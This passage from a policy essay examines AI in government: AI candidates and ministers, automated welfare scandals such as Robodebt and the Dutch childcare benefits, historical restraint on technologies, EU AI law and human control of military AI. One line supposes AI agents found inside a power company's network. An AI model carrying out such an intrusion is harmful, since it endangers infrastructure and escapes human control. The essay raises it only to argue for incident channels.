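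Miller went furthest, because he intended to let VIC, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, make the mayor's decisions. During the campaign, OpenAI said it had acted against VIC for breaking its rules on political campaigning. The company was entitled to enforce its rules, but the episode shows a problem with relying on a commercial model in office. If Miller had won, a company in another state could have shut off the system making the mayor's decisions without consulting anyone in Cheyenne.

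In IE University's 2021 survey, 31 per cent of British respondents favoured giving some seats in parliament to an algorithm, but Gray and AI Steve each won only about 0.3 per cent of the vote. Their results are a poor measure of support for the idea, because independent candidates usually do badly in Britain whatever they propose, and supporters of AI politicians may not have liked these two. Matsuda won about 9 per cent, but he had only two opponents, and some of his voters may just have disliked both. The results show that a promise to obey software isn't enough to win an election, but not how people would vote if a large party made the same promise.

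Gaitana IA is the most carefully designed of these projects. Redondo, a robotics engineer from the indigenous Zenú community, and Rinco, an anthropologist, stood for the two houses of Colombia's congress. Choi Kang-ju (최강주) of the South Korean outlet Dong-A writes that the electoral council first rejected an AI candidacy as unconstitutional, then accepted a "hybrid" in which a human is the legal representative and AI supports the decisions. NDTV's *Meet Gaitana, Blue-Coloured AI Bot Running For A Seat In Colombian Parliament* reports that the ballot would show "IA", the Spanish abbreviation for AI.

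Gaitana's software would summarize a 200-page bill in a few infographics, community members would respond, and the human legislator would vote with the majority. Gaitana would have no opinion of its own, so the plan is closer to direct democracy than to rule by AI. NDTV and Choi both wrote before the election on 8 March, so they describe the plan but don't report how many votes Gaitana won.

Even this design would give the software some power. According to NDTV, Gaitana sorts people's comments into "yes" and "no". Suppose 260 people support a bill and 250 oppose it, but the software misreads six supporters' comments as opposition. The count becomes 254 to 256, and the legislator votes against a bill that the community wanted. Choi describes a simpler process in which people vote directly and the results go onto a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. Direct voting would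 remove the sorting problem, but the blockchain protects only the count, and voters would still know the bill mainly through the software's summary.

Voters also could not enforce the legislator's promise, because in most democracies members of parliament may vote as they like, whatever they promised during the campaign. Redondo said that human ego causes corruption, but his plan would still require voters to trust a human to vote as promised.

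In March 2023, Romania's prime minister introduced Ion, an "AI councillor" meant to analyse and summarise what citizens wanted, and demonstrated it in a live conversation. Kayser-Bril reports that the conversation was staged and that Ion's website stopped responding in early 2025.

### Australia's averaged debts

The automated systems that have done the most documented harm were much simpler than Diella and had no avatar. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. Its central rule was to divide a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and treat the result as their income in each fortnight. If that was more than the person had reported while receiving benefits, the government told them to explain the difference or repay the money.

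An invented example shows the error. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights, she truthfully reports no income and receives benefits. The program divides her yearly income of A$26,000 evenly, as if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the program calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights without work, and she gets a demand for A$5,850 that she doesn't owe.

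Australian law based benefits on what people earned each fortnight, so an average couldn't prove a debt. Officials had sometimes used averages before, but they had also asked employers for records. The new scheme made recipients prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips that were years old. At its peak, it sent about 20,000 notices a week, roughly as many as officials had previously issued in a year. At the old rate, officials would have needed more than 20 years to reach everyone who received an unlawful demand.

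In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging didn't fit the law. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against debts based on averages. The government didn't appeal, so no higher court made a ruling that would have bound it in other cases, and it kept sending demands to everyone else. It conceded only in November 2019, when a case reached the Federal Court, and agreed in 2020 to refund the money.

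When Justice Murphy approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, called the scheme "crude and cruel". The commission had heard from mothers whose sons killed themselves after receiving demands for payment.

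### The Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of abusing childcare benefits. Many had made small mistakes or lacked a document. Under the authority's all-or-nothing rule, a parent who couldn't account for part of the costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. A family that received €12,000 and underpaid its own share of the costs by €200 could owe the full €12,000. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros, and many lost homes, jobs or marriages.

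From 2013, officials used a risk model to score each family's application, and they checked those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the officials received no information about why the model had picked an application. They could overrule the model in theory, but they failed Weizenbaum's test because they didn't know the basis for its selections.

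The software was only part of the cause. A separate anti-fraud team had targeted whole groups of parents for using the same childcare agency. People had chosen the all-or-nothing rule, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it for years. If the tax authority had picked files at random, the same rule would have ruined other families, though probably fewer from immigrant backgrounds. In Australia, by contrast, the program's calculation produced the false debts.

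Parents, a lawyer who represented some of them, journalists and two members of parliament gradually exposed the injustice. The court changed its interpretation of the rule in October 2019, and the tax authority stopped using the risk model in 2020. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself. The government resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and formed the next government. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000.

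### Systems in use now

Neither scheme used anything like a current language model. Robodebt's main calculation would fit in a spreadsheet, and the Dutch model learned from past cases but produced only a score. Newer systems can read text and handle less regular cases, so they can do some work that used to need a trained official. Two recent examples differ greatly in how much power they involve.

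In 2025, the British government tried out Consult, an AI tool that sorts the public's replies to government consultations into themes. In its first live test, it processed more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and officials checked the results. This is ordinary decision support, and the main danger is that an unusual but important reply disappears into a broad theme, which can also happen when a tired official sorts the replies. One inexpensive check is to compare the tool's themes with those that people find on their own.

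WISeR, the American programme that Schneier and Sanders criticised, has more direct consequences. Since January 2026, companies in six states have used AI to help decide whether Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, should approve certain treatments. The government says a licensed clinician, not a machine, must make any final decision to refuse. But it pays the companies a share of the money saved on care they judge unnecessary. If that share were 10 per cent, refusing a $10,000 treatment would earn a company $1,000, and approving it would earn nothing.

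The government says it will adjust payments for quality and audit the companies, which may restrain them. As with the official in the hospital tender, whether the clinician really decides depends on her workload and on how her employer reacts when she disagrees with the software. The share of refusals that patients overturn on appeal would also help show how well the programme works, although, as in Australia, many people never appeal.

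### Titles without power, and power without a title

It helps to judge an AI system's power by what would happen if someone switched it off. Diella had a title and a speech in parliament, but if Albania switched it off, people would find e-Albania harder to use and, as far as anyone has shown, every tender would continue as before. Australia's Robodebt had neither a title nor a speech, but if the government had switched it off in 2017, hundreds of thousands of people would never have received a false debt demand.

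A ban on AI ministers would therefore have been easy to pass but would have prevented none of the harm described here. It could still be worth having, because an AI minister with real authority would be dangerous, and giving an AI the title might make it easier to grant that authority later. But to limit the power of automated systems, lawmakers would also need rules for ordinary software, covering who must check a decision before it takes effect, how much time the reviewer has, and what happens to everyone else's case when one person wins an appeal.

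The two scandals give some support to the causal half of Claim A. In Australia, a limited task grew from occasional averaging by officials to thousands of automatic demands a week, and stopping it took years. But people did stop both schemes, through courts, journalists and parliaments that the software didn't control. Both governments carried on because ministers wanted to save money or look tough on fraud and ignored the warnings they received, not because the technology forced them to. These two known cases also don't show how often automated decisions go wrong, because similar errors may remain hidden elsewhere and systems that work well rarely make the news.

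Albania has appointed an AI minister, Diella, but so far only in name. Other governments could copy the title with little effort, and it would attract attention. They would gain much less from giving an AI a minister's authority. Albania hasn't yet tried to give Diella that authority, and its Constitutional Court says an AI cannot have it.

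## Technologies that societies held back from, and those they did not

Albania hasn't given Diella the authority it announced, but one government's hesitation over one year is weak evidence against Claim B's prediction that someone will go ahead. Other technologies have longer histories. People who make this prediction often assume that whatever can be built will be built. A single counterexample would refute that as a general law, but a government deciding whether to hold back needs to know how often restraint has worked, and under what conditions.

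### Temptations that people resisted

The research group behind AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but didn't pursue it, because of concerns about harm that wouldn't directly affect them. A firm that drops a product because it would lose money doesn't count. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated:

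| Case | Estimated value given up | Since | What held people back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments it would need |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 | Local protests grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
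| Vaccine challenge trials (infecting volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine) | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for Covid-19 | 1974 | Ethics boards get the blame for harm but little credit for faster research |

AI Impacts is much less sure of these cases than the numbers suggest. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says that it is written more confidently than its author believes, and that the biggest doubt is over who would have gained from the technologies. An earlier Covid vaccine would have saved many lives, but it might not have earned its manufacturer any more money, so the temptation to make one could have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. The same doubt applies to geoengineering, because its benefits would be spread across the world. Warming also hasn't yet done enough damage to make the absence of geoengineering surprising.

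Nuclear power is the most convincing example of the three, because a utility or a government that builds reactors can keep much of the gain. France built many reactors, while neighbouring Italy banned them. But AI Impacts thinks public support for the present nuclear safety rules is "gravely mistaken", so this may be a case where societies were wrong to hold back.

Geoengineering also shows that one person can break a scientific taboo. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Outdoor experiments still met opposition, so restraint on them continued.

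AI Impacts lists another eleven plausible cases that it has not investigated, from airships to the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Its definition excludes restraint that protects the party holding back. That makes sense for studying how far ethical concern can overcome self-interest, but Claim B fails whenever nobody goes ahead, whatever their motives. Several of the best-documented cases involve both ethical concern and self-interest.

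### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues objected that the bacterium might escape and spread, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments that most worried the signatories.

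No laboratory is known to have ignored the letter, though dozens could have, and doing so might have led to a famous discovery. The pause lasted seven months, until about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to its risk. The US National Institutes of Health made these rules a condition of its grants in 1976.

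The rules came under strain once the work became valuable. In 1977 a San Francisco team competing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA before the Institutes had certified it. The team said it destroyed the results and started again. The expected harm had not appeared by then, and the Institutes soon relaxed the rules.

Asilomar is good evidence that competing scientists can all stop for a few months, but not that they can give up something useful permanently, because they never tried to.

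### Biological weapons

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. Its officials doubted the weapons were reliable, and the country already had nuclear weapons. It also had reason to discourage a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It has no inspection system.

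The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From about 1973 it used a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, as cover, and tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

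One of the most capable parties to the ban broke it almost from the start and hid its programme for well over a decade. AI Impacts gives this as its best example of a government secretly doing something widely considered unethical. Iraq also built biological weapons in the 1980s.

Most states that could make biological weapons don't appear to have done so, and no government openly claims the right to have them. That is probably a real achievement, but it is hard to measure, because the Soviet Union also appeared to comply with the ban for years while secretly violating it.

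### Nuclear weapons

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons came when only the United States had them. In June 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear work, with penalties that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. Neither side yielded, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

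*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons that researchers have drawn from this failure. One researcher, Boudreaux, argues that a proposal that locks in one nation's technological lead can't be expected to look fair to its rivals. The review also notes that a new technology can briefly make ambitious plans politically possible. Better drafting might not have saved this proposal, however, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb the year before.

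Later limits were less ambitious and worked better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine are known or believed to have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept international inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States had also promised to protect allies such as West Germany and Japan, so they had less need for a bomb of their own.

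India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq and Libya joined and secretly broke the rules, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil all gave up work that could have led to a bomb. Dozens of countries have gone without the most powerful weapon ever made for more than half a century, although many of them could have built it.

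### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s, several armies had worked on portable lasers that could permanently blind soldiers at a distance. These weapons would be silent, and a blinded soldier needs others to look after him. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against them, arguing that deliberately blinding people for life was cruel even by the standards of war.

In October 1995, states agreed a protocol that bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The United States cancelled such a weapon the same month. A Chinese company had already offered one for sale at arms fairs, but China joined the protocol too. More than 100 states now belong to it, and no army is known to have used blinding lasers widely. The nearest thing to a violation came in 2003, when troops from North Korea, which isn't a party, reportedly shone a laser, perhaps a Chinese-made one, at American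 helicopters without injuring anyone.

The ban has lasted three decades without inspections, but it is narrow. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle people temporarily, even though some of these lasers can damage eyes by accident. Armies could accept the protocol largely because it forbids one purpose rather than the technology itself, so they gave up very little.

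### Editing human embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and later generations inherit the change. Parents who carry a serious disease could use it to protect their children. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a 2025 meeting in California where enthusiasts discussed using it to engineer smarter and stronger children. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which dates from 2012, made the basic technique feasible for many laboratories that work with fertility clinics.

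Scientists tried to organise restraint on heritable genome editing before anyone had used it. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, the organisers of a 2015 international summit wanted to rule out edited pregnancies until researchers had solved the safety problems and there was broad agreement to proceed. Two years later, the US academies of science and medicine concluded that trials might one day be permissible for serious diseases. They called for neither a moratorium nor an immediate start. Their committee's co-chair, Alta Charo, said the procedure was "not ready now" in KEDT's *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK* (2017).

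It was still unclear who would decide when embryo editing was ready for use. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He went ahead although nearly all his colleagues thought it far too early, which makes this very close to the unilateralist's curse. The children didn't need the edit, because fertility clinics could already prevent a father from passing on HIV.

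A Chinese court jailed him for three years and, according to Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing*, fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). Nobody else has announced the birth of a baby from an edited embryo since, and China made implanting such embryos a specific crime in 2021. In May 2025, leaders of several gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium and for funders to withdraw money from anyone who broke it.

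The technical argument for waiting is getting weaker. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports two studies that used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Both found less chromosome damage than the older method tends to cause. But in some embryos the edit reached only some of the cells, and both teams found unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA. The ethicist Laurie Zoloth also points out that there is no way to test a pregnancy without creating a child.

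Parents usually have an alternative to embryo editing, because clinics can test embryos and implant one without the disease, but this doesn't help everyone. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a couple who went through several rounds of treatment to avoid passing on a mutation that causes bowel cancer. They got one healthy embryo and lost the pregnancy. They have since invested in Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to persuade Congress to lift its ban on the regulator considering trials of edited embryos. At least one other American company, Preventive, is doing similar work.

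Governments are tightening the rules on reproductive genome editing. Hunt counts 70 countries that ban it by law. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* reports that on 17 July 2026 Japan's parliament passed penalties of up to ten years in prison for implanting an edited embryo. Japan's earlier ban carried no punishment, and the new one takes effect in July 2027, according to UA.News' *Японія запровадить покарання за репродуктивне редагування геному*. Laboratory research remains legal there. Charo now fears "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open wherever the law is loosest.

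Restraint on gene editing has therefore survived one open violation and become stronger, but it is less clear whether it would survive a safe technique. People who object to designer babies would still object, but those who object only because editing is dangerous now would have to reconsider. The latter are in the same position as readers who accept only Weizenbaum's weaker argument.

### Mirror life

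Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that prey on bacteria might fail to recognise or stop it, though nobody can confirm this without making one.

The journalist Tom Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that scientists first warned in 1992 against making mirror organisms, but the European Union, the United States and China went on to fund related projects, some as late as 2019. In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had once wanted to make mirror organisms themselves. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators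 on a large American grant for mirror-cell research.

No group is now known to be trying to create mirror life, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that it could become possible in ten to 30 years. Official bodies have followed the scientists in calling for limits. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a moratorium. On 20 July the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work of this kind would need new legislation. The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved.

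Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes the pause to five conditions. The field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous part, the community was small, no state had staked its position on being first, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. The column suggests that all five were necessary. One case can't show that, and other cases count against it. For example, states had invested heavily in nuclear weapons before most of the limits on them existed, yet those limits still did some good.

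The pause is also less than two years old, and the organism is at least several years away, so scientists have so far given up only a distant goal with hardly any practical benefit. Giving up the research that leads towards it will be harder, because mirror molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones, which makes them promising as drugs. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that scientists disagree about how early in this research a ban should start. Starting too early would stop useful medicine, but starting too late would leave a rogue group only a few steps from making the organism.

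### Comparing the cases

| Technology | Military value | Who could go ahead | How visible | Checks | Substitutes | Moral revulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Little at first | Dozens of laboratories | Mostly to colleagues | None, then grant conditions | Safer experiments | Weak; people feared accidents |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | Dozens of states | Low | No inspections | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Strong |
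| Nuclear weapons | Very high | One state in 1946, dozens later | High for tests and large plants | Inspections | Protection by an ally | Strong against use, weaker against possession |
| Blinding lasers | Modest | Many states | High once used | No inspections | Other weapons, dazzling lasers | Strong |
| Edited embryos | None | Many laboratories and clinics | Low unless announced | Licences in some countries | Embryo testing | Strong but divided |
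| Mirror life | Doubtful, since it could spread to its makers | Nobody yet | Low | Grant conditions | Mirror molecules | Weak; people fear catastrophe |

No single column explains the results. Both biological weapons and blinding lasers strongly repelled people, but the Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons on a huge scale, while the ban on blinding lasers has largely held. This may be because a secret stock of germs could still be useful in a war, whereas blinding lasers would be exposed as soon as soldiers lost their sight.

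Inspections seem to matter most when states are strongly tempted to cheat. States did not need inspections for blinding lasers because cheating would have gained them little. Nuclear weapons are far more tempting, but making them requires rare materials and large plants, which inspectors can look for. Biological weapons are tempting enough to some governments and easy to hide, and the worst violation involved them.

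In almost every case, having a substitute for the technology made it easier to hold back. Restraint can be uneven because not everyone has a substitute. A country without a powerful ally or a couple without a healthy embryo has more to gain by going ahead.

The more harm one violation does, the better restraint has to work. Nine nuclear powers among more than 190 states may count as a partial success, but a single mirror bacterium could be a disaster for everybody. Suppose 50 laboratories could each make one, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in any year. Over 20 years, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999^1000), even though each laboratory has a 98 per cent chance of never making one.

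### Forgotten inventions and useless ones

These cases are famous, so they are a poor sample. People remember the technologies they use and forget those that somebody quietly dropped. Suppose people built 80 out of 100 tempting technologies and gave up the other 20, but historians remember all 80 and only four of the 20. Restraint would then appear to succeed in about 5 per cent of cases (4 out of 84), when the true figure is 20 per cent.

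The bias can also make restraint look more common than it is. Some technologies that people seem to have resisted would never have worked or made money, so nobody gave anything up. Others may be in use secretly. In 1985, a list of successes might well have included the Soviet Union's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which it was secretly violating. A fairer test would start with technologies that experts at some past date considered feasible and profitable, then find out what happened to each. Without such a test, these cases can show that restraint is possible and suggest what helps it, but we can't use them to estimate how often it succeeds.

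A stronger objection is that restraint lasts only while a technology is of little use. Much of the evidence fits this. The United States gave up biological weapons when it already had more powerful weapons, armies lost little by doing without blinding lasers, and biologists returned to recombinant DNA research within months.

Nuclear weapons are a counterexample to this objection. They are extremely useful to a state that fears invasion, yet most states that could build them haven't. Inspections, sanctions and alliances made the bomb less attractive to those states. A defender of the objection could cite this in reply, but it also shows that people can change how attractive a technology is to those considering it, which is what organised restraint tries to do.

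Restraint can also keep a technology from becoming useful. AI Impacts points out that costs usually fall by a constant fraction each time total production doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost of a reactor by 20 per cent, the second reactor costs 80 per cent as much as the first, and the 16th costs 41 per cent as much (0.8^4). Opponents who stop the industry at two reactors can then argue that the technology is too expensive, although their success is part of the reason.

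This would work badly for AI in government, because firms will keep improving the same models for other customers. A commenter on *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* also argues that policymakers will find it harder to win support for strict rules on AI, because a company can train and deploy a system within a year and might break even a few years later, much sooner than the owner of a nuclear plant. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that governments may become unable to restrain advanced AI as the hardware spreads to more countries.

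### What this means for political roles

Appointing an AI system to office has most of the features that made restraint easier. An appointment has no legal force unless the government makes it public, so anyone who can read a country's laws and official notices can check whether it has an AI minister or judge, without inspectors. A human minister with AI support is a good substitute because they can work almost as fast. And one country's AI minister doesn't spread to other governments, so an agreement among 190 states could survive a few violations that would defeat a ban on mirror life.

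Governments could accept such a ban, as they accepted the one on blinding lasers, because they would give up very little, but it would not prevent another Robodebt.

An official's silent reliance on AI advice is much harder to restrain. Suppose a judge pastes a case file into a chatbot at home, reads the answer and signs it as her own ruling. She saves an evening's work, while the risk falls mainly on the people in the case. AI Impacts set out to study this kind of temptation, and millions of officials could face it. The ruling would look like any other, and the judge may lawfully use the same program to summarise documents. AI Impacts raises a similar difficulty about data centres, because one that trains an AI can look just like one that updates a search engine, whereas a nuclear power station is easy to recognise. The Soviet Union hid a programme with tens of thousands of staff for years,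 and a judge's use of a chatbot would be far easier to hide.

Funders can enforce some limits on how a technology is used. American health officials could enforce the Asilomar rules because they paid for the research, and a ministry has similar power because it pays for its officials' software. It can buy AI systems that record every question and answer, and block other systems on office computers. But it can't control what officials do on their own phones, just as the American ban on funding mirror life doesn't apply to privately funded research.

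Professional norms can deter people more strongly than fines. AI Impacts thinks doctors would have shunned a drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics, and that this would have been worse for the company than a fine. Judges who thought it shameful to sign a ruling they hadn't reasoned out themselves might restrain each other in the same way. Such a norm would be easiest to establish while most judges still write their own rulings, since it is hard to shame people for doing what all their colleagues do.

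Giving AI military command is the worst case, because the temptation could be as strong as it was with nuclear weapons, but inspectors would have no reactor or test explosion to find. The Soviet germ-weapons programme is the closest match among the cases here.

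## Limits on AI set by law and agreement

Governments have begun to write limits on AI into law, and since July 2026 some AI companies have slowed parts of their own work. Laws about public decisions mostly restrict what an authority may do with AI, not the technology itself, much as the ban on blinding lasers restricts what armies may do with lasers. Slowing AI development means giving up some of the technology, at least for a while, so the incentives against it are much stronger.

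### Public decisions under European law

The European Union's AI Act has no rule against AI ministers. The closest rule is the ban on social scoring in Article 5, which has applied since February 2025. Public authorities and companies may not use AI to rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. For example, a city can't use an AI score to refuse a family a nursery place because the parents return library books late. Most official scoring remains legal. The city can still score the application on income and distance from the nursery, and a tax office can still score returns for signs of fraud.

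Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including those that help authorities decide on welfare, asylum and policing, or help judges apply the law. Developers must build these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Under Article 26, the authority using a system must assign its oversight to someone with the necessary training and power. These duties come close to Weizenbaum's test, but no law can make an official willing to overrule a ranking if doing so would hurt her career.

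Public procurement isn't on the high-risk list, so Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to an AI system that ranked bids for a hospital in an EU country. The whole Act also excludes systems that a state uses only for defence or national security.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. An amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. No European authority has to comply with it yet, so nobody knows whether it works.

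Article 22 of an older EU privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has since 2018 given people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them seriously. There are exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception lets a parliament automate welfare decisions by passing a law. The right belongs only to individuals, so a building firm that lost the hospital tender couldn't rely on it.

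Having somebody sign a decision doesn't necessarily stop it from being "solely" automated, because courts have looked at whether the human involvement was meaningful. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber's human review was little more than symbolic when the company shut drivers out of its app for alleged fraud. The same year, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By this reasoning, the ranking in the second year of the hospital tender was itself the decision, whoever signed it.

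The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must protect democratic institutions, the separation of powers and the independence of judges from harmful uses of AI, and give people a way to challenge decisions that significantly affect their rights. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them, leaves each government some choice over how to deal with other companies, and excludes national defence. It has no court of its own. A government that wanted an AI judge could argue that the judge was perfectly independent, so the treaty gives opponents grounds to object but doesn't clearly prohibit AI judges. Albania's Constitutional Court went further by holding that AI can't replace an official's powers.

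### Human control of weapons

The AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty do not cover military systems, so the limits on AI commanders are mainly statements by leaders. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Their statement is not legally binding and covers only the final decision. AI could still judge whether an attack was under way and recommend a response, and in a crisis lasting minutes this might determine what the leader decides.

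In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. More than 100 states voted for it, but most of them have no nuclear weapons and so gave up nothing by supporting it. The United States and Russia voted against it, and General Assembly resolutions on such matters aren't binding.

Donald Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This covers far more than nuclear weapons. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included it. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the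 Trump administration's name for AI.)

The agreement also depends on what "major" and "involved" mean. A commander who approves 300 targets in an hour has 12 seconds for each, yet she is still involved in every strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents.

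The United States also wants more autonomous military systems. Seven weeks before Bessent's interview, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability in the military have not passed. Bessent didn't describe any way for either country to check that the other keeps its word.

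The two governments did at least agree in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and open a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Bessent's stated aims for the dialogue include sharing good practice for testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in control (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The incident channel could be useful even if the two sides agree on nothing else. If Chinese officials found American AI agents inside a power company's network, they would urgently want to know whether anyone had ordered the attack.

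### A supplier that refused

Companies can also set limits on the state. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, it asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The talks failed, and on 3 March 2026 Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from his department's supply chain.

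By then the department had other suppliers. Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work, and OpenAI had announced an agreement at the end of February. OpenAI said its contract kept the same two limits that Anthropic had wanted. But the terms it published allow all lawful purposes, and bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, so a later policy change wouldn't loosen the contract. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

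This is a very direct test of the replaceability argument. Anthropic refused and, as the argument predicts, the department had a replacement within days. But the refusal may still have made a difference. OpenAI had to explain in public what it had agreed to, and it got a written restriction on surveillance that the department might not have offered a supplier who asked for nothing. That is a guess, though, and the restriction may turn out to be weak.

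The test also applied only to suppliers such as Anthropic, which the department could replace. The department itself had no rival, because nobody else can order an American military strike. If Congress banned fully autonomous weapons, the number of companies willing to supply the software would no longer matter.

Anthropic went to court twice because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled in its favour under the law on sabotage by an "adversary". The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

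On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that because this law covers risks from "any person", the majority thought it could apply to a supplier that wasn't hostile. The judges concluded that the government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

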